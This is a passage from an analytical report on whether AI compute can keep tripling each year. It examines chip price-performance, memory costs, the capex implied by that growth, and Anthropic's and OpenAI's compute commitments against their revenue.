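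Some of that money bought more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), compared with 141 on the older H200. The extra memory lets a chip run larger models and serve more users without raising its H100e count. If memory was about 60 per cent of the $52 billion, it still came to only around a sixth of the $196 billion that buyers paid for finished chips in 2025, so price-performance could improve quickly even as memory became more expensive.

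The price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest rises in memory prices. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270 per cent in 2026, after a 64 per cent rise in the second half of 2025. The firm thought HBM prices could rise by another 70 to 140 per cent in 2027. It expected memory and flash storage together to make up 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

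TrendForce expects the companies' capex to grow by 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027, so if it was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Subtracting the shares for memory and storage leaves 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. The companies would spend 50 per cent more in 2027 but have about a tenth less for processors, buildings and power equipment. They would not get much more memory either, since TrendForce expects the supply of server memory and HBM, counted in bits, to grow by 27 per cent.

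Other estimates are much lower. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that the research firm SemiAnalysis put memory at 30 per cent of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2026, up from 8 per cent in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware also reported that Microsoft told investors higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $25 billion of its $190 billion budget for 2026, or 13 per cent. Microsoft's figure is the only one of the three from a buyer's own accounts, but it covers only the price increase and not the whole memory bill, so it does not contradict the others.

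SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 chip to rise by up to 20 per cent by the end of 2026. If prices rose 20 per cent across the market in a year when new designs would otherwise have raised price-performance by 49 per cent, the gain would be 24 per cent (1.49 ÷ 1.2). Some buyers have signed long-term contracts since the spring of 2026 that cap prices. Cloud companies can also order systems with less memory, which lets them keep up the number of chips they buy but reduces the work each one can do.

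### What it would cost to keep tripling

At the current rate of chip improvement, spending must double each year for compute additions to triple (3 ÷ 1.49 = 2.01). In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Josh You assumed the industry's AI capex would be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. From that start, threefold growth requires $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. The table compares these sums with the world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projected in April 2026, at market exchange rates. The IMF gives figures for 2027 and 2031, and the figures for the years between assume steady growth.

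| Year | Capex for threefold additions | World output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $132 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | $138 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | $145 trillion | 2.8% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | $151 trillion | 5.3% |
| 2031 | $16 trillion | $158 trillion | 10.1% |

The starting trillion covers buildings, power equipment and cooling as well as chips, but the 49 per cent applies only to chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership of a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Spending on buildings and power still roughly doubles if each gigawatt costs what it does now. Each year's chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so tripling the computing power added means adding 2.1 times as many gigawatts.

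The result is quite sensitive to how fast chips improve:

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Where the rate comes from | Spending growth needed | Capex in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2023 to mid-2024 | 2.8× | $8.0 trillion |
| 35% | Epoch AI's lower estimate | 2.2× | $4.9 trillion |
| 49% | Trend since 2023 | 2.0× | $4.1 trillion |
| 66% | Top of the range for that trend | 1.8× | $3.3 trillion |
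| 91% | 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | $2.5 trillion |

Even if compute per dollar kept improving at the 2025 rate, which came from one unusually good chip generation, spending would have to rise by almost 60 per cent a year for the compute added annually to keep tripling. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and compute per dollar improved at its trend rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.8 trillion in 2029. Tripling the gigawatts added each year, as Amodei projected, would take $9 trillion in 2029, because the number of watts a dollar buys has hardly changed.

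### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. To gauge how much further that share could rise, You's newsletter for Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. He did not try to account for all the rest, but he named smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations as likely users. Google and Meta also need many of their own chips to choose what people see in their feeds and search results.

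Suppose the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, as OpenAI did up to 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3), doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the total supply because they already hold most of it.

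Newer figures suggest less time. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Together with OpenAI's 1.74 million, that was 18 per cent of the world's operating compute if new chips take three months to install, or 24 per cent if they take six. The world's capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, rather than threefold. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI are competing for the same chips, and with them included, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of operating compute on the three-month assumption. The table gives the time until a group's share would reach 80 per cent if its compute quadrupled every year.

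| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Growth in world compute | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 2.6× | 3.2 |
| All five | 38% | 3× | 2.6 |
| All five | 38% | 2.6× | 1.7 |

In the last row, the room for growth runs out in the autumn of 2027. All five developers are unlikely to keep quadrupling their compute together for that long, but the row shows why a calculation for only two companies overstates the room for growth. One developer's compute can also grow because another's shrinks. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's compute but didn't change the total for the five.

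The remaining compute is also hard to get. Long-term cloud contracts tie up much of it, so a developer that wants more may have to buy out another customer or pay higher prices. You thinks that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason for the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

Once the leading developers' share stops rising, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadruples its additions. Spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold each year (4 ÷ 1.49), from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7.2 trillion in 2029, about 5 per cent of world output. You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy, but he does not expect progress to halt without it. With flat spending, the industry would still add chips every year, and the chips would keep improving.

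### An earlier forecast that used the same factors

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass human researchers within three years. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the leading developer's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year to the end of 2027. Dean multiplied 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's compute by 1.5-fold annual growth in the leader's share, using OpenAI to represent the leader.

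Dean derived the world figure from the supply of parts, whereas the identity for additions starts from spending. He expected each square millimetre of AI chip to do 1.35 times as much work each year, and manufacturers to make 1.65 times as much chip area. The supply of HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, limited the area. He thought suppliers of both would double their raw output each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, reducing the usable gain to 1.65-fold.

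By the end of 2025, the forecast had underestimated supply but was close on share. The measured figures below come from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and of OpenAI's compute.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 4.9 million |
| Compute added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.3 million |
| World compute, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
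| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Growth in world compute, 2025 | 2.1× | 3.0× |
| Yearly growth in the leader's share | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Yearly growth in the leader's compute | 3.4× | 4.5× |

World compute grew faster than Dean expected partly because he had overestimated how many chips already existed. Annual additions are a fairer comparison, and they grew 2.7-fold in 2025, against the 2.2-fold he projected. Higher spending explains part of the difference. Dean projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but by May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year before the end of the year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 137 million H100e at the end of 2027, instead of the 100 million Dean projected.

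The close match on share deserves less weight because it rests on one company and one year, and the range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is wide enough that its share could have grown anywhere from 1.1-fold to 1.9-fold. For 2026 and 2027, Dean also assumed that the full cost of an H100e, including the data centre around it, would fall from $25,000 to $15,000 in two years, but rising memory prices work against that. After 2027, he expected a shortage of processor wafers to cut growth in chip area to about 1.25-fold, which would slow growth in world compute to about 1.7-fold a year.

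### Longer training runs

Training compute has grown faster than anyone's stock of chips, in large part because developers have run the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, chips became 1.41 times as fast each year, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold annual growth, a little below the 4.2-fold growth it measured directly, because some models lack data for some factors. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the number of chips accounts for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

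Among the leading language models, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. There are economic reasons to expect it to stop. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and algorithms it has on that day. If it waits, it can start with better ones, but it has less time before its deadline. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year and the run lasts L years. The useful computation finished by the deadline is then proportional to

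L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4. The best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. If chips improve by 49 per cent a year, it is 8 months. At the measured pace, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

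The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way. But if training runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). For the wider set of models since 2018, it would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold.

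Developers could make up for this by giving each run a larger share of their chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent of it went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Final runs also took a minority of this spending at two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong, with 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about a single video model. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

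If OpenAI still uses about 10 per cent of its compute for its largest run, it could triple that run without new chips by raising the share to 30 per cent. It could do this only once or twice, and it would have to give up some of the experiments that show which ideas are worth a large run. Denain and Wu note that companies at the frontier depend on these experiments more than the companies that follow them do.

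## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending plans assume

AI developers sign contracts for compute a year or more before the chips start running, and they owe the money whether or not their business keeps growing. These contracts are therefore better evidence of what the developers are counting on than their executives' forecasts, which can be revised without penalty.

A plan relies strongly on the threefold trend if the company can meet its fixed payments only by growing at close to that rate. It relies weakly if the company needs only to use the capacity it has ordered and find customers who pay for it. In the second case, the company can survive a slowdown, although it will end up smaller than it hoped.

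This reliance test compares the fixed payments with the revenue left after other costs, and any shortfall with the company's cash. Anthropic published most of these figures in autumn 2026, but OpenAI has published few of them.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before its initial public offering (IPO). The filing left the total of its commitments blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted, and MarketWatch estimated that they could reach $807 billion. An amendment on 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure.

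Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, up from $69.8 billion in the earlier amendment.

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters story on a confidential September draft of the prospectus, quotes the draft's terms for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The table compares the terms in that draft with the latest amounts for each supplier, mostly from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

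| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | About $121 billion | Pays any shortfall in use, to July 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Terms similar to Google's, to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, to May 2033 |

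In the September draft, Anthropic described about 80 per cent of its planned $518 billion of spending with six partners as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the draft's obligations to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $413.7 billion. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD, so most of the spending Anthropic could cancel was with SpaceXAI.

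The 80 per cent figure may not apply to the newer total, which is much larger and includes other deals. The calculations below treat all $900.9 billion as fixed, though Anthropic's contracts are probably more flexible than that.

The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that set no fixed dollar amount, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. Most of that sum is for Google's chips.

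Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with the company than it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver. The company is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

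Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline. It gave no number for either statement, but the accounts are detailed enough to calculate one.

### The bill for the next twelve months

Anthropic's fixed payments for the next year, $70.7 billion, are 3.3 times the $21.7 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the twelve months to September 2026. It spent $18.8 billion of that in the first nine months of 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic sets its IPO at 83 dollars per share* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this was $14.4 billion more than a year earlier, which puts spending in the first nine months of 2025 at about $4.4 billion. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter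 thezvi, which leaves $2.9 billion for the last quarter.

Spending rose steeply during those twelve months, however. Subtracting the first half's $8.9 billion from the nine-month figure leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, or $39.5 billion at an annual rate. The next year's payments are only 1.8 times that rate, so part of the 3.3-fold increase from one year to the next had already happened by the third quarter.

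Anthropic's revenue must also cover costs other than compute. Its operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. Excluding compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, about $5.7 billion went to staff, marketing, sales partners and everything else, a third of the quarter's $17.0 billion revenue. If that share holds, Anthropic needs $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute, or about $106 billion to cover $70.7 billion of compute.

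Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. It has to triple its sales in a year to pay its fixed compute bill out of revenue, so by that comparison it depends heavily on rapid growth.

Most of the required growth has already happened, though. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month before. The required average of $106 billion over the year to September 2027 is about 30 per cent above the October level, and three more months of growth like October's would take the run rate past it. If sales stopped growing at the end of October, about $54 billion would remain after other costs, and the company would have to draw about $17 billion from its cash.

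### The bill to 2030

Payments that grow by about 25 per cent a year from the first year's amount would add up to the total to the end of 2030, though the actual schedule may be less smooth. The table compares this path with one in which Anthropic's spending doubles each year, which is roughly what tripling compute each year would cost if chips keep improving at the current rate. The revenue columns again assume $1.50 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute.

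| Year to 30 September | Fixed payments, rising 25% a year | Revenue needed | Spending that doubles each year | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | $106 billion | $71 billion | $106 billion |
| 2028 | $88 billion | $133 billion | $141 billion | $212 billion |
| 2029 | $110 billion | $166 billion | $283 billion | $424 billion |
| 2030 | $138 billion | $207 billion | $566 billion | $848 billion |
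| Four years | $408 billion | | $1,061 billion | |

Staying on a threefold path would cost Anthropic more than $1 trillion by September 2030. Its commitments through December 2030 come to 43 per cent of that, or 59 per cent if it also spent the full $175 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts before 2031. The commitments would still fall short if the path started from a lower base. Doubling spending each year from the $21.7 billion of the past twelve months would cost $651 billion over the four years.

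Spending that rises 25 per cent a year buys about 1.9 times as much compute each year as the year before (1.25 × 1.49, the yearly growth in compute per dollar). Anthropic may buy more than this, because it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has had no reason yet to order most of what it may want in 2029. The contracts set a minimum for its spending, and that minimum rises much more slowly than threefold annual growth in compute would require.

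Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It closed its IPO on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of these, so the company raised $91.6 billion before fees. Business partners including Google and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The three amounts total almost $250 billion.

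If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have $45 billion a year left for compute after other costs. The fixed payments in the table would exceed that by $25 billion, $43 billion, $65 billion and $93 billion in successive years. Anthropic's cash would just cover the total shortfall of about $226 billion. The remaining commitments, about $449 billion over the fifteen years from 2031, average only $30 billion a year.

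By the reliance test, Anthropic's contracts rely weakly on the threefold trend. They depend on customers continuing to buy about as much as they do now, not on compute or revenue tripling again.

If customers leave and revenue is half its third-quarter rate, the shortfalls over the four years add up to about $317 billion and the cash runs out during the fourth year. Some of Anthropic's funding would also be at risk, since Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The Broadcom notes let Anthropic defer part of its chip rent at compounding interest, which lowers its payments in the early years and raises them later.

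*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up Anthropic's own research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If Anthropic believes this, it will want to match its rivals' spending. If they double their spending every year, Anthropic needs the revenue on the right-hand side of the table, which is $848 billion by 2030, or 24 times what it earned in the past year.

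Anthropic could give up that ambition without defaulting, because it has not signed contracts for most of the spending. It can also move the chips it has already ordered between uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar spent. At that ratio, it could earn the $106 billion it needs next year with about $16 billion of serving compute, less than a quarter of the compute it has to pay for. However, it might not find enough customers at those prices.

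### Amodei's case for ordering less than he expects to need

Anthropic's commitments deliberately fall short of its ambitions. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic must secure its computing capacity years ahead, when it can only guess at the sales that will pay for it. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which he thinks growth has about a 90 per cent chance of beating.

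He quantified the danger in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel two months later. Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that expected this growth could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027. If its revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion by then.

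Patel pressed Amodei on why he did not buy more compute, given how soon he expects AI to match a large body of expert workers. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about when such AI would arrive, but much less sure how quickly businesses would adopt it and so how soon it would bring in revenue. A delay of a year or two in adoption would ruin a company that had already signed contracts for the compute, even though such a delay is minor in the history of a technology.

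The faster a company plans to grow, the more dangerous a delay in revenue becomes. If a company expects revenue to grow by a factor of G each year and that growth arrives a year late, it has only 1/G of the revenue it expected when its compute bill is due. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was 58 per cent of its revenue. The table shows what happens to a company that plans to keep that ratio but whose revenue arrives a year late.

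| Planned revenue growth | Revenue as a share of plan, if a year late | Compute bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 67% | 87% |
| 2× | 50% | 116% |
| 3× | 33% | 175% |
| 5× | 20% | 291% |
| 10× | 10% | 582% |

If growth comes a year late, a company that planned for 1.5-fold growth can still pay for its compute, though perhaps not its staff. One that planned for threefold growth owes almost twice its revenue and has to borrow or raise the difference. How long it survives then depends on its cash and on whether investors still expect the growth, which a missed forecast makes them doubt. Amodei's example is extreme because he assumes the company spends its entire expected revenue on compute and has no reserves. Anthropic today spends a smaller share of its expected revenue on compute and has a very large reserve.

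His caution has also cost Anthropic money. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the company's capacity, and it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, half of its compute bill for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The extra cost and the donation charge together turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

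Anthropic lost part of one quarter's profit and probably some customers by ordering too little compute, but ordering too much would, on Amodei's figures, put it out of business. A cautious company therefore has good reason to commit to less compute than it expects to need, so its commitments understate the growth its managers expect. As a result, suppliers can't infer 2029 demand from the contracts they hold in 2026.

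Anthropic's purchase commitments, one part of the $900.9 billion, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by September 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September, so the larger commitments don't necessarily mean that Amodei is now planning around a more optimistic case.

### When revenue slows and the bill does not

Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that sales rose by about 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 47 per cent from the second to the third. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Tripling compute each year requires spending to double annually, or grow by about 19 per cent a quarter, so revenue was growing much faster than the spending required.

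That would change if quarterly growth fell by two thirds again, to about 15 per cent, or 1.8-fold in a year. But two data points are a poor basis for such an extrapolation, and the run rate rose by 14 per cent in October alone, a pace that would give another 48 per cent over a full quarter.

Anthropic says it is short of compute, which would limit its growth to the rate at which it can add chips. But part of the slowdown came from discounts and price cuts on new models, which took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 per cent. Mowshowitz blames a run of models that users liked less, at a time when OpenAI's were impressive, and expected a better fourth quarter after the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

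Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also fell in the third quarter of 2026, to $1.72 according to the accounts. It had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Expensive short-term compute explains some of the fall, and the ratio should recover if Anthropic replaces it with cheaper long-term capacity. But Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects a return to profit for a quarter or two and then more losses.

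A simple stress test can estimate how much slowing Anthropic could withstand. It starts from annualized third-quarter figures of $68 billion in revenue and $40 billion in compute spending, and assumes that compute spending doubles each year.

| $ billion a year | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill, doubling | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Revenue growing 1.5× | 68 | 102 | 153 | 230 | 344 |
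| Revenue growing 1.75× | 68 | 119 | 208 | 364 | 638 |
| Revenue growing 2× | 68 | 136 | 272 | 544 | 1,088 |

If revenue grows 1.5-fold a year, which most companies would consider spectacular, the compute bill exceeds it in the second year. At 1.75-fold it does so in the fourth. In general the bill overtakes revenue after

n = ln(68 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(2 ÷ r)

years, where r is the yearly growth factor of revenue. With r at 1.5 this gives 1.8 years. As r approaches 2 the date recedes without limit, and from there on the bill never catches up.

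This comparison leaves out the third of revenue that goes to other costs. Once those are included, a company whose revenue grows 1.5-fold falls $12 billion short in the first year, $58 billion in the second and $167 billion in the third. The three-year total of $237 billion would use up nearly all of Anthropic's cash. In the fourth year alone, the shortfall is more than $400 billion.

If chips keep improving at their recent rate, revenue only has to double each year to pay for compute that triples each year.

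If Anthropic owed the fixed payments instead of the doubling bill, the same 1.5-fold revenue growth would leave it about $3 billion short in the first year, followed by surpluses of $14 billion, $43 billion and $91 billion in the next three. It would be ruined if it kept signing contracts at the pace of the trend after its revenue growth fell below that pace. Because it signs 12 to 18 months ahead, it could sign a year or more of such contracts before the slowdown became clear.

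### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO, so there is no public schedule of its fixed payments. The figures it has published or given investors are mostly targets, which it can miss without breaking a contract.

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times the $16 billion that press reports gave for 2025. For 2027 it has mentioned capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year from the 1.9 GW of 2025. If chips also do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, OpenAI's compute, measured in H100 equivalents, would grow about 3.5-fold a year. Its target up to 2027 therefore implies growth at least as fast as the claimed threefold rate.

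Paying for 12 GW would take a similar rise in revenue. Amodei estimates that renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which puts 12 GW at $120 billion to $180 billion a year. Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue at a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue would have to grow 2.4- to 3-fold a year for two years just to cover the rent, before salaries and other costs. If OpenAI owes the rent on 12 GW, it relies heavily on revenue growing close to threefold a year, or on investors continuing to cover the difference.

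Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI does not owe all of this yet, because it commits capital in instalments as it sees real demand. She added that revenue had tripled each year along with compute, from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and then to more than $20 billion. This steady growth is evidence that OpenAI could sell the compute it added, but its revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt only matches the low end of the rental price. To make a profit, OpenAI has to earn more from each gigawatt as well as add more of them.

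OpenAI's longer-term plans assume much less growth. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion in total on compute by 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026 and starts at $50 billion, spending rises by about 45 per cent a year and reaches some $220 billion in 2030. If price-performance keeps improving on trend, each year's spending would buy about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. Threefold growth would require spending to double each year, for a total of $1.55 trillion, or about two and a half times OpenAI's target. The OpenAI projection that Whitfill and colleagues used also shows a slowdown.

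The targets for 2027 and 2030 are hard to reconcile. On the 45 per cent path OpenAI would spend about $105 billion in 2028, which is less than the rent on 12 GW even at the lowest price. Either the capacity arrives late, it costs less than Amodei's range, total spending to 2030 goes well past $600 billion, or growth almost stops once the 12 GW are running. Each is plausible, and the consequences for the companies that build the data centres would be very different.

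OpenAI does not carry all of this cost itself. It expects to share the cost of its largest infrastructure plan, the $500 billion Stargate project, with the investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Paying in tranches gives OpenAI little protection in 2027. Capacity takes two years to build, so work on most of what OpenAI wants by the end of that year must already be under way, and somebody has agreed to pay for it. Where OpenAI has agreed to pay under take-or-pay terms, it is exposed to a slowdown in much the way Amodei described. Where a cloud company has built ahead of a firm order, OpenAI can wait and the cloud company carries the risk.

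## What cloud companies' and chip suppliers' plans assume

Cloud companies build most of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and chip makers build the factories that supply its chips. Both have to spend well before the revenue arrives, so their budgets show how much growth they will pay for. Forecasts of the largest cloud companies' capital spending, converted into compute, suggest that the compute added each year will grow about threefold in 2026, a little over twofold in 2027 and less than twofold in 2028. The chip suppliers' own plans imply slightly faster growth, but less than threefold.

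Analysts call the largest cloud companies hyperscalers. The usual five are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, though many tallies leave out Oracle.

### From a capex plan to a rate of compute growth

A capex plan is in dollars, so converting it into compute takes three steps:

1. Find how fast total capex is growing.
2. Take out whatever does not buy AI hardware, to get the growth in chip spending.
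3. Multiply by the growth in price-performance, which is 1.49-fold a year on the trend since 2023. If chip prices are rising, use a lower figure.

Goldman Sachs strategists expect hyperscaler capex to grow by about 100 per cent in 2026, 54 per cent in 2027 and 12 per cent in 2028, when it would reach $1.4 trillion, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. TrendForce expects the nine companies it follows, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 per cent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Analysts' average forecast is lower. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028.

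The 49 per cent gain in price-performance falls to 24 per cent if chip prices rise by a fifth, and the last column of the table uses the lower figure.

| Forecast | Year | Growth in capex | Growth in additions, 49% gain | Growth in additions, 24% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, hyperscalers | 2026 | 2.0× | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| | 2027 | 1.54× | 2.3× | 1.9× |
| | 2028 | 1.12× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
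| TrendForce, nine companies | 2026 | 2.06× | 3.1× | 2.6× |
| | 2027 | 1.6× | 2.4× | 2.0× |
| Analysts' average, hyperscalers | 2026 | 1.87× | 2.8× | 2.3× |
| | 2027 | 1.42× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| | 2028 | 1.09× | 1.6× | 1.4× |

Analysts' average forecast for annual spending stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2028 to 2030. The compute added each year would then grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year if the current trend continues.

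Excluding buildings and power equipment barely changes these rates, because their share of the total is steady. Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and 35 per cent into data centres, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) uses almost the same split for the whole AI industry and projects that spending on computing equipment will rise by 34 per cent in 2027 and total spending by 32 per cent. Its underlying projections date from March and already look low, but the split has changed little.

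Taking out non-AI spending matters more. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts only hyperscaler capex above its 2022 level as AI investment. Vanguard puts the 2022 level at $159 billion. Subtracting that from every year of Goldman's path gives AI capex growth of 2.6-fold in 2026, 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.1-fold in 2028. Compute additions would then grow 2.5-fold in 2027, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, and their growth would not slow until 2028.

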